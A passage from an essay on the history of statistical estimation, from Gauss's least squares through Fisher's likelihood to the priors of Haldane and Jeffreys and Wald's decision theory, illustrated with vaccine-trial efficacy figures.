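This is the normal distribution, and h measures the precision of the observations. The factor h/√π makes the total probability one. Gauss credited the integral that gives this factor to Laplace, but the astronomer Oriani noted in a list of corrections to the book that Euler had found it first.

With this law, the posterior is proportional to exp(−h² · Σ(xᵢ − μ)²), so it peaks where the sum of squared errors is smallest. Gauss had therefore justified the method of least squares, which also works for several unknowns, such as the elements of an orbit.

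The derivation shows that errors would have to be normal if the arithmetic mean were always the most probable value, as *Theory of Probability. An Elementary Treatise against a Historical Background* (2018) also explains, but it doesn't show that real errors are normal. Under Laplace's law exp(−|e|), the most probable of the three observers' times was the middle one. Gauss relied on astronomers' general acceptance of the arithmetic mean, and critics have called his argument circular.

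If errors are normal, Gauss's mode and Laplace's median give the same estimate. The sum of squared errors equals n(μ − x̄)² plus a constant, where x̄ is the arithmetic mean of the observations, so the posterior under a uniform prior is a normal curve centred on x̄. Its mode, median and mean are therefore equal, however few observations there are.

The choice does matter for the precision h, which Gauss estimated in an 1816 paper translated as *Gauss on Precision of Observations*. For m errors whose squares add up to S, he took the posterior for h to be proportional to hᵐ · exp(−h²S), which peaks at h = √(m/2S). He then converted this value into the probable error, the size that half of all errors exceed, and called the result its most probable value:

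0.6745 · √(S/m)

But changing the scale moves a posterior's peak, as it does for VE. If Gauss had converted the whole density before finding its peak, his formula would have had m + 2 in place of m, which lowers the estimate by 9% when there are ten errors. The figure he got is the maximum likelihood estimate. Hald (1999), in *On the history of maximum likelihood in relation to inverse probability*, observes that some of the estimates called "most probable" in this period would now be called "most likely".

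### From the mode to mean squared error

After reading Gauss's book, Laplace found another justification for least squares. He had just proved that the average of many independent errors is approximately normal for almost any error law (a central limit theorem). Least squares was therefore a good method for large samples even if the individual errors were not normal.

In memoirs of 1821 and 1823, Gauss gave a justification that also covers small samples. He dropped the most probable value and looked for the estimate with the smallest mean squared error. For repeated measurements of one quantity, the argument is short. Take a weighted average of the observations with weights wᵢ that add up to one, so that the estimate is right on average. If the errors are independent and have the same variance σ², the variance of the estimate is σ² · Σwᵢ². Now write each weight as 1/n + dᵢ, where the dᵢ add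 up to zero:

Σwᵢ² = 1/n + Σdᵢ²

This is smallest when every dᵢ is zero, which gives the arithmetic mean. *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026) states the general result, now called the Gauss–Markov theorem, that least squares has the smallest variance among unbiased linear estimators.

Gauss's new criterion differs from the squared error that leads to the posterior mean because he kept the true value fixed and averaged over the errors that observers might make. He therefore needed neither a uniform prior nor a normal error law. However, his theorem compares only weighted averages of the observations. If errors follow Laplace's law exp(−|e|) and there are many observations, the median, which the theorem does not cover, has only about half the variance of the arithmetic mean.

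On 28 February 1839, Gauss wrote to the astronomer Friedrich Bessel about the "metaphysics" of his 1809 argument. *Theory of Probability and Statistics as Exemplified in Short Dictums* (2021) interprets the word as a speculative principle that may not match reality, since it led to a single error law for everything. The Russian mathematician Andrei Markov preferred Gauss's later approach because it "does not obscure the conjectural essence of the method", and said it involved no claim that its values were the most probable. Gauss, however, had described its results as the most plausible.

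### Why the choice seldom mattered

With many observations, the posterior for a proportion is nearly normal, as Laplace's work on births demonstrated. Let p be the observed proportion, x/n. Near its peak, the logarithm of the posterior is approximately

constant − (θ − p)²/(2s²), where s² = p(1 − p)/n

This is the logarithm of a normal curve with standard deviation s. The terms left out make the curve lopsided, but they matter less as n grows, because the probability concentrates near the peak. The gap between the mean and the mode is

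(x + 1)/(n + 2) − x/n = (1 − 2p)/(n + 2)

It shrinks as 1/n, whereas the standard deviation shrinks only as 1/√n. The next table compares the Paris births with two of the vaccine results, using a uniform prior on each proportion.

| Proportion | Counts | Mode | Mean | Standard deviation (points) | Gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boys among Paris births | 251,527 of 493,472 | 50.9709% | 50.9709% | 0.07 | 0.00006 |
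| Vaccinated among Pfizer's cases | 8 of 170 | 4.7% | 5.2% | 1.7 | 0.31 |
| Vaccinated among AstraZeneca's low-dose cases | 3 of 33 | 9.1% | 11.4% | 5.3 | 0.44 |

For the births, Laplace could have reported any of the three summaries with no meaningful change in the result. Astronomers often had only a few observations, but the summaries still agreed if the errors were close to normal. The summaries differed noticeably again in the vaccine trials because the counts were small.

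Gauss's 1809 method was easy to use and spread through nineteenth-century textbooks. Stigler notes that many of them left out the uniform prior, which Gauss had thought necessary to justify the method. In 1837 the German engineer Gotthilf Hagen derived least squares using an argument that Hald identifies as maximum likelihood. The formulas were the same with or without the prior, so readers could use them without deciding whether they were maximising the probability of the unknown value or the probability of the data.

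## Fisher's break with the uniform prior and the replies to him

Some nineteenth-century critics thought that the uniform prior had no basis. In 1854 the logician George Boole pointed out that there is more than one way to be ignorant about an urn of black and white balls. If every proportion of white balls is equally probable, a run of white balls makes the next one likely to be white, as Laplace had found. But if each ball is independently as likely to be white as black, the balls already drawn tell us nothing about the rest, and the probability of white stays at 1/2. John Venn, who defined probability as a frequency in a long series, objected to the rule of succession, which gives a probability of 4/5 to anything that has happened three times out of three. Ronald Fisher (1890–1962), the English statistician and geneticist who with Jerzy Neyman did most to end the use of uniform priors,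 often cited Boole and Venn as having settled the matter. Aldrich (2008), in *R. A. Fisher on Bayes and Bayes' Theorem*, notes that the historian Sandy Zabell doubts whether their criticism was so decisive. People had kept using inverse probability despite it, and Fisher thought this was because the critics had offered nothing to replace it.

### A relative probability

Fisher published his first paper in 1912, while he was still an undergraduate. Edwards (1997) reprints it with a commentary in *Three Early Papers on Efficient Parametric Estimation*. In the paper, Fisher multiplied the probabilities of the observations for each possible set of values of the unknowns. He called the set with the largest product "the most probable set of values", and ten years later he named it the maximum likelihood estimate.

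The phrase suggests a posterior mode like Gauss's, but Fisher mentioned no prior. At the end of the paper he insisted that P "is a relative probability only". We may compare its values at two points, but we may not integrate it over a range to get the probability that the true value lies there.

This restriction affected Fisher's own example, estimating the variance of normally distributed errors when the true value is also unknown. Let S be the sum of the squared deviations of n measurements from their average. Maximising P over both unknowns gives a variance of S/n. T. L. Bennett, a lecturer, had integrated P over the true value before finding the peak, which gives S/(n − 1), or 25% more when there are five measurements. Fisher called this integration illegitimate, though a Bayesian with a flat prior would accept it.

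In 1922 Fisher wrote that he must "plead guilty" to having based his 1912 argument on the principle of inverse probability, and historians disagree about what he was admitting. Stigler thinks Fisher had tacitly adopted Gauss's Bayesian approach. Aldrich (1997), in *R. A. Fisher and the Making of Maximum Likelihood 1912–1922*, accepts the admission but argues that Fisher used "the principle" to mean only a rule about ratios. If the data are three times as probable under hypothesis X as under Y, the rule makes X three times as probable as Y. The textbooks Fisher had learned from used this step without mentioning a prior.

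Edwards (1997), in *What Did Fisher Mean by "Inverse Probability" in 1912–1922?*, also concludes that Fisher distinguished inverse probability, which compared one value with another, from a full Bayesian analysis. His best evidence is the timing of two statements. In a paper dated October 1920, Fisher wrote that his criterion didn't depend on any prior. The Royal Society received the paper with the guilty plea in June 1921. The two statements contradict each other unless Fisher saw a difference between the principle of inverse probability and a uniform prior.

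Aldrich and Edwards seem closer to what Fisher believed, since someone who thought P was a posterior would have had no reason to forbid integrating it. But Stigler is right about what the argument needed, because the rule about ratios works only if X and Y are equally probable beforehand, as Fisher admitted in 1922.

### The quarrel over a correlation

Fisher, in *Frequency Distribution of the Values of the Correlation Coefficient in Samples* (1915), worked out how the correlation r in a small sample varies around the correlation ρ in the whole population. (A correlation measures, from −1 to 1, how closely two quantities such as the heights of brothers go together.) He then used his criterion to find the "most probable value" of ρ, which for n pairs is roughly

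r · [1 − (1 − r²)/(2n)]

Two years later Karl Pearson, who edited *Biometrika*, took up this estimate with Soper, Young and two other colleagues in *Distribution of Correlation Coefficient in Small Samples*. They multiplied the sampling density by a prior for ρ, stated that Fisher had set this prior equal to a constant, and attacked that choice.

Their main objection came from experience. They had tabulated nearly 400 correlations between measurements of the human femur and over 300 for the skull, and the distributions were far from flat. For twenty pairs of brothers, they would expect a correlation near 0.5. If the sample was incompatible with that, they would suspect a measurement error or some disturbing selection. They also came close to the problem of scale in a footnote on standard deviations. The spread of people's heights is almost zero in light years and enormous in microns, so they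 doubted that "equally likely from zero to infinity" meant anything.

They did not oppose priors in general, but wanted them based on past results. They also conceded that a flat prior does little harm in a large sample, even if we know something about ρ. In small samples, they thought Fisher's correction had little practical value. With five pairs and r = 0.30, a fuller solution of his equation gives 0.26, a trivial change for an estimate with a standard deviation of nearly 0.5.

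Fisher was angry. Pearson rejected his reply, and the Italian journal *Metron* published it in 1921. In the passages Aldrich quotes, Fisher denies having appealed to Bayes' theorem or to an equal distribution of ignorance. He points out that he would have found the same best value if he had worked with z, a transformation of the correlation r. If his method assumed that all values of r were equally common, then by the same reasoning it would also assume that all values of z were equally common, and they can't both be true.

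This is a good answer about the calculation, but Pearson's group had reason to read Fisher as they did. In a 1916 letter to Pearson, Fisher had described his own criterion as "derived from the Principle of Inverse Probability". D'Agostini and Esposito later inferred a uniform prior for Pfizer similarly, from matching numbers, but without such a letter to support them.

### An angle instead of a proportion

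Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, made the argument about scales concrete with Bayes's own problem, estimating a proportion p from x successes in n trials. Instead of p, he suggested, we might equally have measured an angle φ, defined by

sin φ = 2p − 1

As p goes from 0 to 1, φ goes from −90° to 90°. Someone who knows nothing about p also knows nothing about φ, and so could take all angles as equally probable. This gives p a 20% probability of being below 0.1, compared with 10% if p itself is uniform.

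To convert the posterior back to p, we need the rate at which p changes with φ, which is cos φ/2, or √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the likelihood by this rate gives a posterior density for p proportional to

p^(x − 1/2) · (1 − p)^(n − x − 1/2)

Fisher stopped here and noted that the result was inconsistent with the posterior from a uniform p. To find its peak, we set the slope of the logarithm to zero:

(x − 1/2)/p = (n − x − 1/2)/(1 − p), so p = (x − 1/2)/(n − 1)

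For AstraZeneca's low-dose group, with 3 vaccinated cases out of 33, the case share at the peak is 2.5/32, or 7.8%, instead of 9.1%, which gives a VE of 91.5% instead of 90.0%. For Pfizer, the case share at the peak falls from 4.7% to 4.4%.

Maximum likelihood gives the same answer on both scales. In terms of φ, the likelihood is proportional to (1 + sin φ)ˣ(1 − sin φ)ⁿ⁻ˣ, which is greatest when sin φ = (2x − n)/n. This corresponds to p = x/n.

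Bayes has a better reply than Fisher realised. In his scholium he had defended the uniform prior by assuming that every number of successes is equally probable beforehand, which involves neither p nor φ. With two trials, a uniform p makes 0, 1 and 2 successes equally probable, whereas a uniform φ gives them probabilities of 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8. Edwards remarks that Fisher overlooked this "cunning argument". The argument justifies the uniform prior only for someone who accepts that ignorance makes the counts equally probable, and it applies only to proportions, not to a correlation or a standard deviation.

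Fisher also had an objection that doesn't involve a continuous scale. Suppose X and Y are the only explanations of a result and we treat them as equally probable. Someone then divides X into two versions that differ in some irrelevant way. If we now treat all three explanations as equally probable, the odds on X double. A Bayesian can avoid this by splitting X's probability between its two versions, but that requires judging which differences are relevant, and we have no basis for that judgement if we know nothing about the explanations.

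### A measure that cannot be added up

Fisher introduced the word "likelihood" in 1921 to distinguish his measure from probability. With Pfizer's 8 and 162 cases, the likelihood of a vaccine efficacy of 95% is nearly 11 times that of 90%. The ratio is the same if we express the two efficacies as the vaccinated group's share of cases, 4.8% and 9.1%, or as the corresponding angles.

Probabilities, however, depend on the scale on which the prior is flat. A narrow range of VE around 95% is about 11 times as probable as an equally narrow range around 90% if the prior is flat in VE, but about 21 times as probable if it is flat in the log rate ratio. Fisher therefore allowed comparisons between single values of VE but not between ranges.

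Fisher (1930), in *Inverse Probability*, compared the likelihood of "A or B" with "the stature of Jackson or Johnson", which we don't know until we know which person is meant. If A and B can't both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their separate probabilities, but likelihoods don't add in this way.

Having rejected the uniform prior, Fisher accepted in 1922 that a sample gives no information about the probability that p lies between any two named values. He also warned that values with nearly the maximum likelihood can't be considered unlikely, so reporting only the peak of the likelihood would leave out most of the information.

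### Two arbitrary steps that cancel

In the 1930 paper Fisher pointed out that the mean and the mode of a distribution generally change when we convert it to another scale, for example from men's times over 100 yards to their speeds, while the median stays the same.

Fisher then explained why Gauss's method had worked so well. Gauss had assumed a uniform prior and then taken the mode, and both choices depend on the parameter's scale. If we change the scale and make both choices again, the two effects cancel and the estimate stays the same. Fisher concluded that neither step is logically justified, but that each "is necessary to eliminate the errors introduced by the other". Maximum likelihood gives the same answer without either step.

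Fisher, a fierce critic of inverse probability, added that if the posterior had "any objective reality at all", we should prefer its mean or median to its mode. D'Agostini and Esposito, who do believe in their posterior, also recommend the mean. Their agreement makes Gauss's early practice of using the mode harder to defend, whether or not one accepts inverse probability.

Maximum likelihood estimates don't depend on the parameter's scale, but they can depend on whether we use the full data or a summary. In the variance example, the full set of measurements gives S/n, but if we keep only the value of S and maximise its probability, we get S/(n − 1). Before 1922 Fisher used the distribution of a summary in this way for correlations, and Aldrich finds no explanation of why he stopped. The vaccine model doesn't have this problem, because the maximum likelihood estimates of the case share and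 VE are the same whether we keep or eliminate the background rate.

Kirstine Smith, a Danish statistician in Pearson's laboratory, had raised a different difficulty in 1916. For continuous measurements, the probability of the exact observations is infinitely small, so it isn't obvious why we should care where it is greatest. Gauss had given much the same reason for abandoning his own use of the mode. Fisher eventually answered by judging estimates by how they perform in repeated samples. He argued that maximum likelihood had the smallest possible error for large samples, though he admitted in 1922 that he had no rigorous proof. This defence needs no prior, but it is weakest for small counts, where the choice of estimate matters most.

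### Haldane and the chromosomes

In 1932, Haldane wanted to find a more reasonable assumption than a uniform prior. Etz and Wagenmakers (2017) quote his paper at length in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*. Haldane, a geneticist, thought that scientists nearly always have a rough idea of the prior from studying similar populations. For example, he thought that someone estimating the proportion of females in a large human population should give little weight to values outside 40% to 60%.

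Haldane's best example was a primrose, *Primula sinensis*, which has twelve pairs of chromosomes of about equal size. Two genes chosen at random lie on different pairs with probability 11/12, and then half of the offspring are expected to be "cross-overs", with new combinations of the two traits. If the genes lie on the same pair, the cross-over rate can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2, with no value strongly favoured. His prior therefore put a probability of 11/12 on a rate of exactly 1/2 and spread the remaining 1/12 evenly below it.

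If 160 of 400 seedlings are cross-overs, the maximum likelihood estimate of the cross-over rate is 0.40. Haldane calculated that these data reduce the probability of the genes being on different chromosomes from 92% to 2.8% and give a mean cross-over rate of 0.403, so the prior hardly matters. With 16 cross-overs among 40 seedlings, the maximum likelihood estimate would again be 0.40, but the probability of different chromosomes would still be about 94% and the mean about 0.49. In that case 0.40 would be a poor guess for anyone who knew about the chromosomes.

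Fisher had little reason to object to this calculation. In 1930 he had written that if we know how the populations arise, working out the distribution of the unknown is "a perfectly direct argument", and we may take its mean, mode or median as we like. The chromosomes come close to providing that knowledge. For a new vaccine, the closest substitute is a record of earlier vaccines, and people can disagree about which ones to include.

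Haldane also hoped to give maximum likelihood a foundation in inverse probability, which Fisher didn't welcome. Haldane noted that the prior needs to be flat only near the observed value, because the likelihood is negligible elsewhere. This is a much weaker assumption than complete ignorance, and it explains why the results of large studies hardly depend on the prior.

How large a study must be for a prior to count as locally flat depends on how quickly the prior changes. Pfizer's interval for vaccine efficacy (VE) ran from about 90% to 98%. A prior flat in the log rate ratio, converted to a density for VE, increases fivefold over that range. It and a prior flat in VE therefore can't both count as locally flat. Six months into the trial, the interval was about 89% to 93%, and over that range the same density increases only 1.6-fold.

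### Jeffreys and priors from a rule

Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist, wanted a theory of how scientists learn general laws. The philosopher C. D. Broad had shown in 1918 that a uniform prior makes this almost impossible. Suppose that a population has n members and that every number with some property, from none to all n, is equally probable. If we examine m of them and all have the property, the probability that the whole population has it is

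(m + 1)/(n + 1)

Under a uniform prior, after a thousand successes and no failures in a sample from a population of a million, the probability that every member is a success is still only 0.1%. Jeffreys called this result preposterous. He and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch proposed giving a definite prior probability to the law that every member is a success.

Haldane applied the same idea to counts of zero. Let k be the prior probability that an event never happens, with the rest spread evenly over all possible rates. After n trials without the event, the probability that it never happens is

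(n + 1)k/(nk + 1)

With k = 0.1 and n = 30, this is 78%, the figure used in the earlier example of complete protection against severe disease. Etz and Wagenmakers suggest that Haldane's paper may have encouraged Jeffreys to turn his own idea into working statistical tests. They also point out that Jeffreys had derived "Haldane's prior" about eight months before Haldane published it.

Jeffreys brought his work together in *Theory of Probability*, first published in 1939. He and Fisher used the word probability differently. For Fisher it was a ratio of frequencies, so without a known population of vaccines there could be no probability that VE exceeds 90%. Jeffreys meant a reasonable degree of belief, and he used equal prior probabilities to express formally that we don't know which hypothesis is true. Fisher's complaint that nobody has observed the frequencies doesn't apply to this definition.

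The definition doesn't resolve the objection about scale, but Jeffreys's 1946 rule does, because it leads to the same prior on every scale. For a proportion, that prior is flat in Fisher's angle φ. Fisher had chosen φ to show how arbitrary a uniform prior is, although he remarked that φ was for some purposes "the more suitable variable".

Jeffreys's rule makes the prior depend on how the trial was meant to end, a weakness that likelihood does not have. If AstraZeneca had planned to stop its low-dose comparison at 33 cases in total, the rule would give Beta(1/2, 1/2) for the case share. If it had planned to stop at 30 control cases, the prior would instead be proportional to θ^(−1/2) · (1 − θ)⁻¹. The same 3 and 30 cases then give a mean VE of 88.1% under the first plan and 87.9% under the second. The difference is tiny, but it is odd for a prior opinion about the vaccine to depend on the plan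 for stopping the trial.

### Wald and the choice of a loss

Between 1939 and his death in 1950, the mathematician Abraham Wald developed a theory that treats choosing an estimate as a decision. We state the loss from each possible error, then calculate a method's average loss over repeated trials for every possible true value. On this view, we can't say whether the mode or the mean is the right summary until we have specified the loss.

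Take the squared error in the case share θ. For the observed share x/n, its average over repeated trials is

θ(1 − θ)/n

and for the flat-prior mean, (x + 1)/(n + 2), it is

[nθ(1 − θ) + (1 − 2θ)²]/(n + 2)²

With 170 cases, as in Pfizer's trial, the observed share does better when the true VE is above 83%, and the flat-prior mean does better from there down to a VE far below zero. Choosing between them therefore depends on which efficacies we consider plausible, and that judgement is itself a prior.

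Wald also proved that, under broad conditions, if no other method does at least as well for every true value and better for some, a method is the best one for some prior, or a limit of such methods. The observed share is such a limit, because the posterior mean approaches it as both parameters of the beta prior shrink to zero. The theorem is a strong reply to Fisher because it starts from his own test, performance in repeated samples, and still leads to priors. But it doesn't require the statistician to believe the prior, and it doesn't determine which one to use.

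Fisher rejected the use of loss functions in scientific work. People use published results for purposes that nobody can foresee, so he thought that a single loss function for them was a pretence. The vaccine trials partly support him, because a regulator, a health service and someone combining ten trials need different things from the same 33 cases. His objection is a reason to publish the data or the whole likelihood, but it doesn't show that the maximum likelihood estimate is the best single number for any of these users.

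### Does maximum likelihood hide a prior?

D'Agostini and other modern Bayesians hold that likelihood estimates are sound when they approximate a flat-prior analysis. The best argument for this view is that people interpret the results as probabilities. A doctor who reads that a vaccine's efficacy is 95%, with an interval from 90% to 98%, concludes that the efficacy is probably in that range. That conclusion requires a prior, even if nobody has stated one. If the likelihood alone determines the answer, the prior must be roughly flat on the scale in use. This view also explains the failures of maximum likelihood, such as an estimated efficacy of 100% based on three control cases.

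Fisher's answer is that the same range can mean different things. In 1921 he discussed the "probable error", which gives a range of about 0.67 standard errors on each side of an estimate. For the Pfizer trial, this range is a vaccine efficacy (VE) of roughly 93.7% to 96.1%, calculated on the log rate ratio scale. With a flat prior on that scale, a Bayesian would say that the true VE has about a 50% probability of being in the range. Fisher would say that the range contains the values whose likelihood is at least about 80% of the maximum, without giving a probability that the true VE is in it.

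Fisher made a similar point in 1930 about a correlation of 0.99 from four pairs of observations. He calculated a lower limit of about 0.765 for the correlation in the population, using a rule whose limits are too high in 5% of samples, whatever the prior. He then noted that some prior would give a 10% posterior probability that the correlation is below 0.765. The two percentages don't conflict, because 5% is how often the rule fails over many samples, while 10% is the share of populations below 0.765 among those that produced a sample correlation of exactly 0.99.

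The algebra also fails to single out a flat prior. Besides being the mode under a uniform prior on θ and the mean under Haldane's prior, x/n is the best estimate under the uniform prior if we divide the squared error by θ(1 − θ), so that the same error counts for more near 0 or 1. We then have to minimise the posterior average of (d − θ)²/(θ(1 − θ)), and the solution is

d = E[1/(1 − θ)] / E[1/(θ(1 − θ))] = x/n

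Calculating a maximum likelihood estimate requires no hidden prior. A reader assumes a prior when they treat the estimate or its interval as a statement about where the true value probably lies. D'Agostini is right that many readers do this, and the flat-prior analysis has the advantage of making their assumption explicit. But his criticism is of how people interpret likelihood estimates, and Fisher had already warned against the same habit.

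### What the objections hit

Fisher's argument about scales is strongest against the mode. A better prior doesn't solve the problem, as the next table shows for AstraZeneca's low-dose group. All the figures come from the same posterior, based on the Jeffreys prior. Each row gives summaries calculated on a different scale and then converted to VE.

| Scale | Mode | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
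| VE | 92.1% | 89.5% | 88.1% |
| Case share | 91.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% |
| Log rate ratio | 88.5% | 89.5% | 90.0% |

On the scale of Fisher's angle, the posterior's mode is 90.0%, the same as the observed efficacy. People who agree on this posterior can still report modes that differ by up to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the scale they use.

The mean also moves, by 1.9 points in the table. This matters less, because the purpose of an estimate often determines the scale, as it does for a forecast of infections. Wald's theory gives the general version of this argument. Fisher's objection does not apply to the median, but it does rule out calling the mean the best summary without saying what the summary is for.

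Pearson's group criticised the prior, so their objection applies to the mean and the median as much as the mode. If a flat prior describes what we know about correlations or vaccines badly, everything calculated from the posterior is affected, including the probability of passing a threshold. Broad's example is also about the prior. A uniform prior assigns zero probability to a value being exactly 0, 1/2 or 1, and choosing a different summary won't change that. The remedy for both objections is a better prior, such as Haldane's for chromosomes or one based on past trials, along with a check on how much the answer changes under other priors.

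Likelihood avoids all of these objections because it assigns no probabilities to values of VE. A health service therefore can't use likelihood alone to calculate how many infections to expect when VE is uncertain, nor can a regulator use it to calculate the probability that a vaccine is at least 50% effective. Fisher spent much of his later career looking for a way to calculate such probabilities without a prior, but few statisticians accepted his solution.
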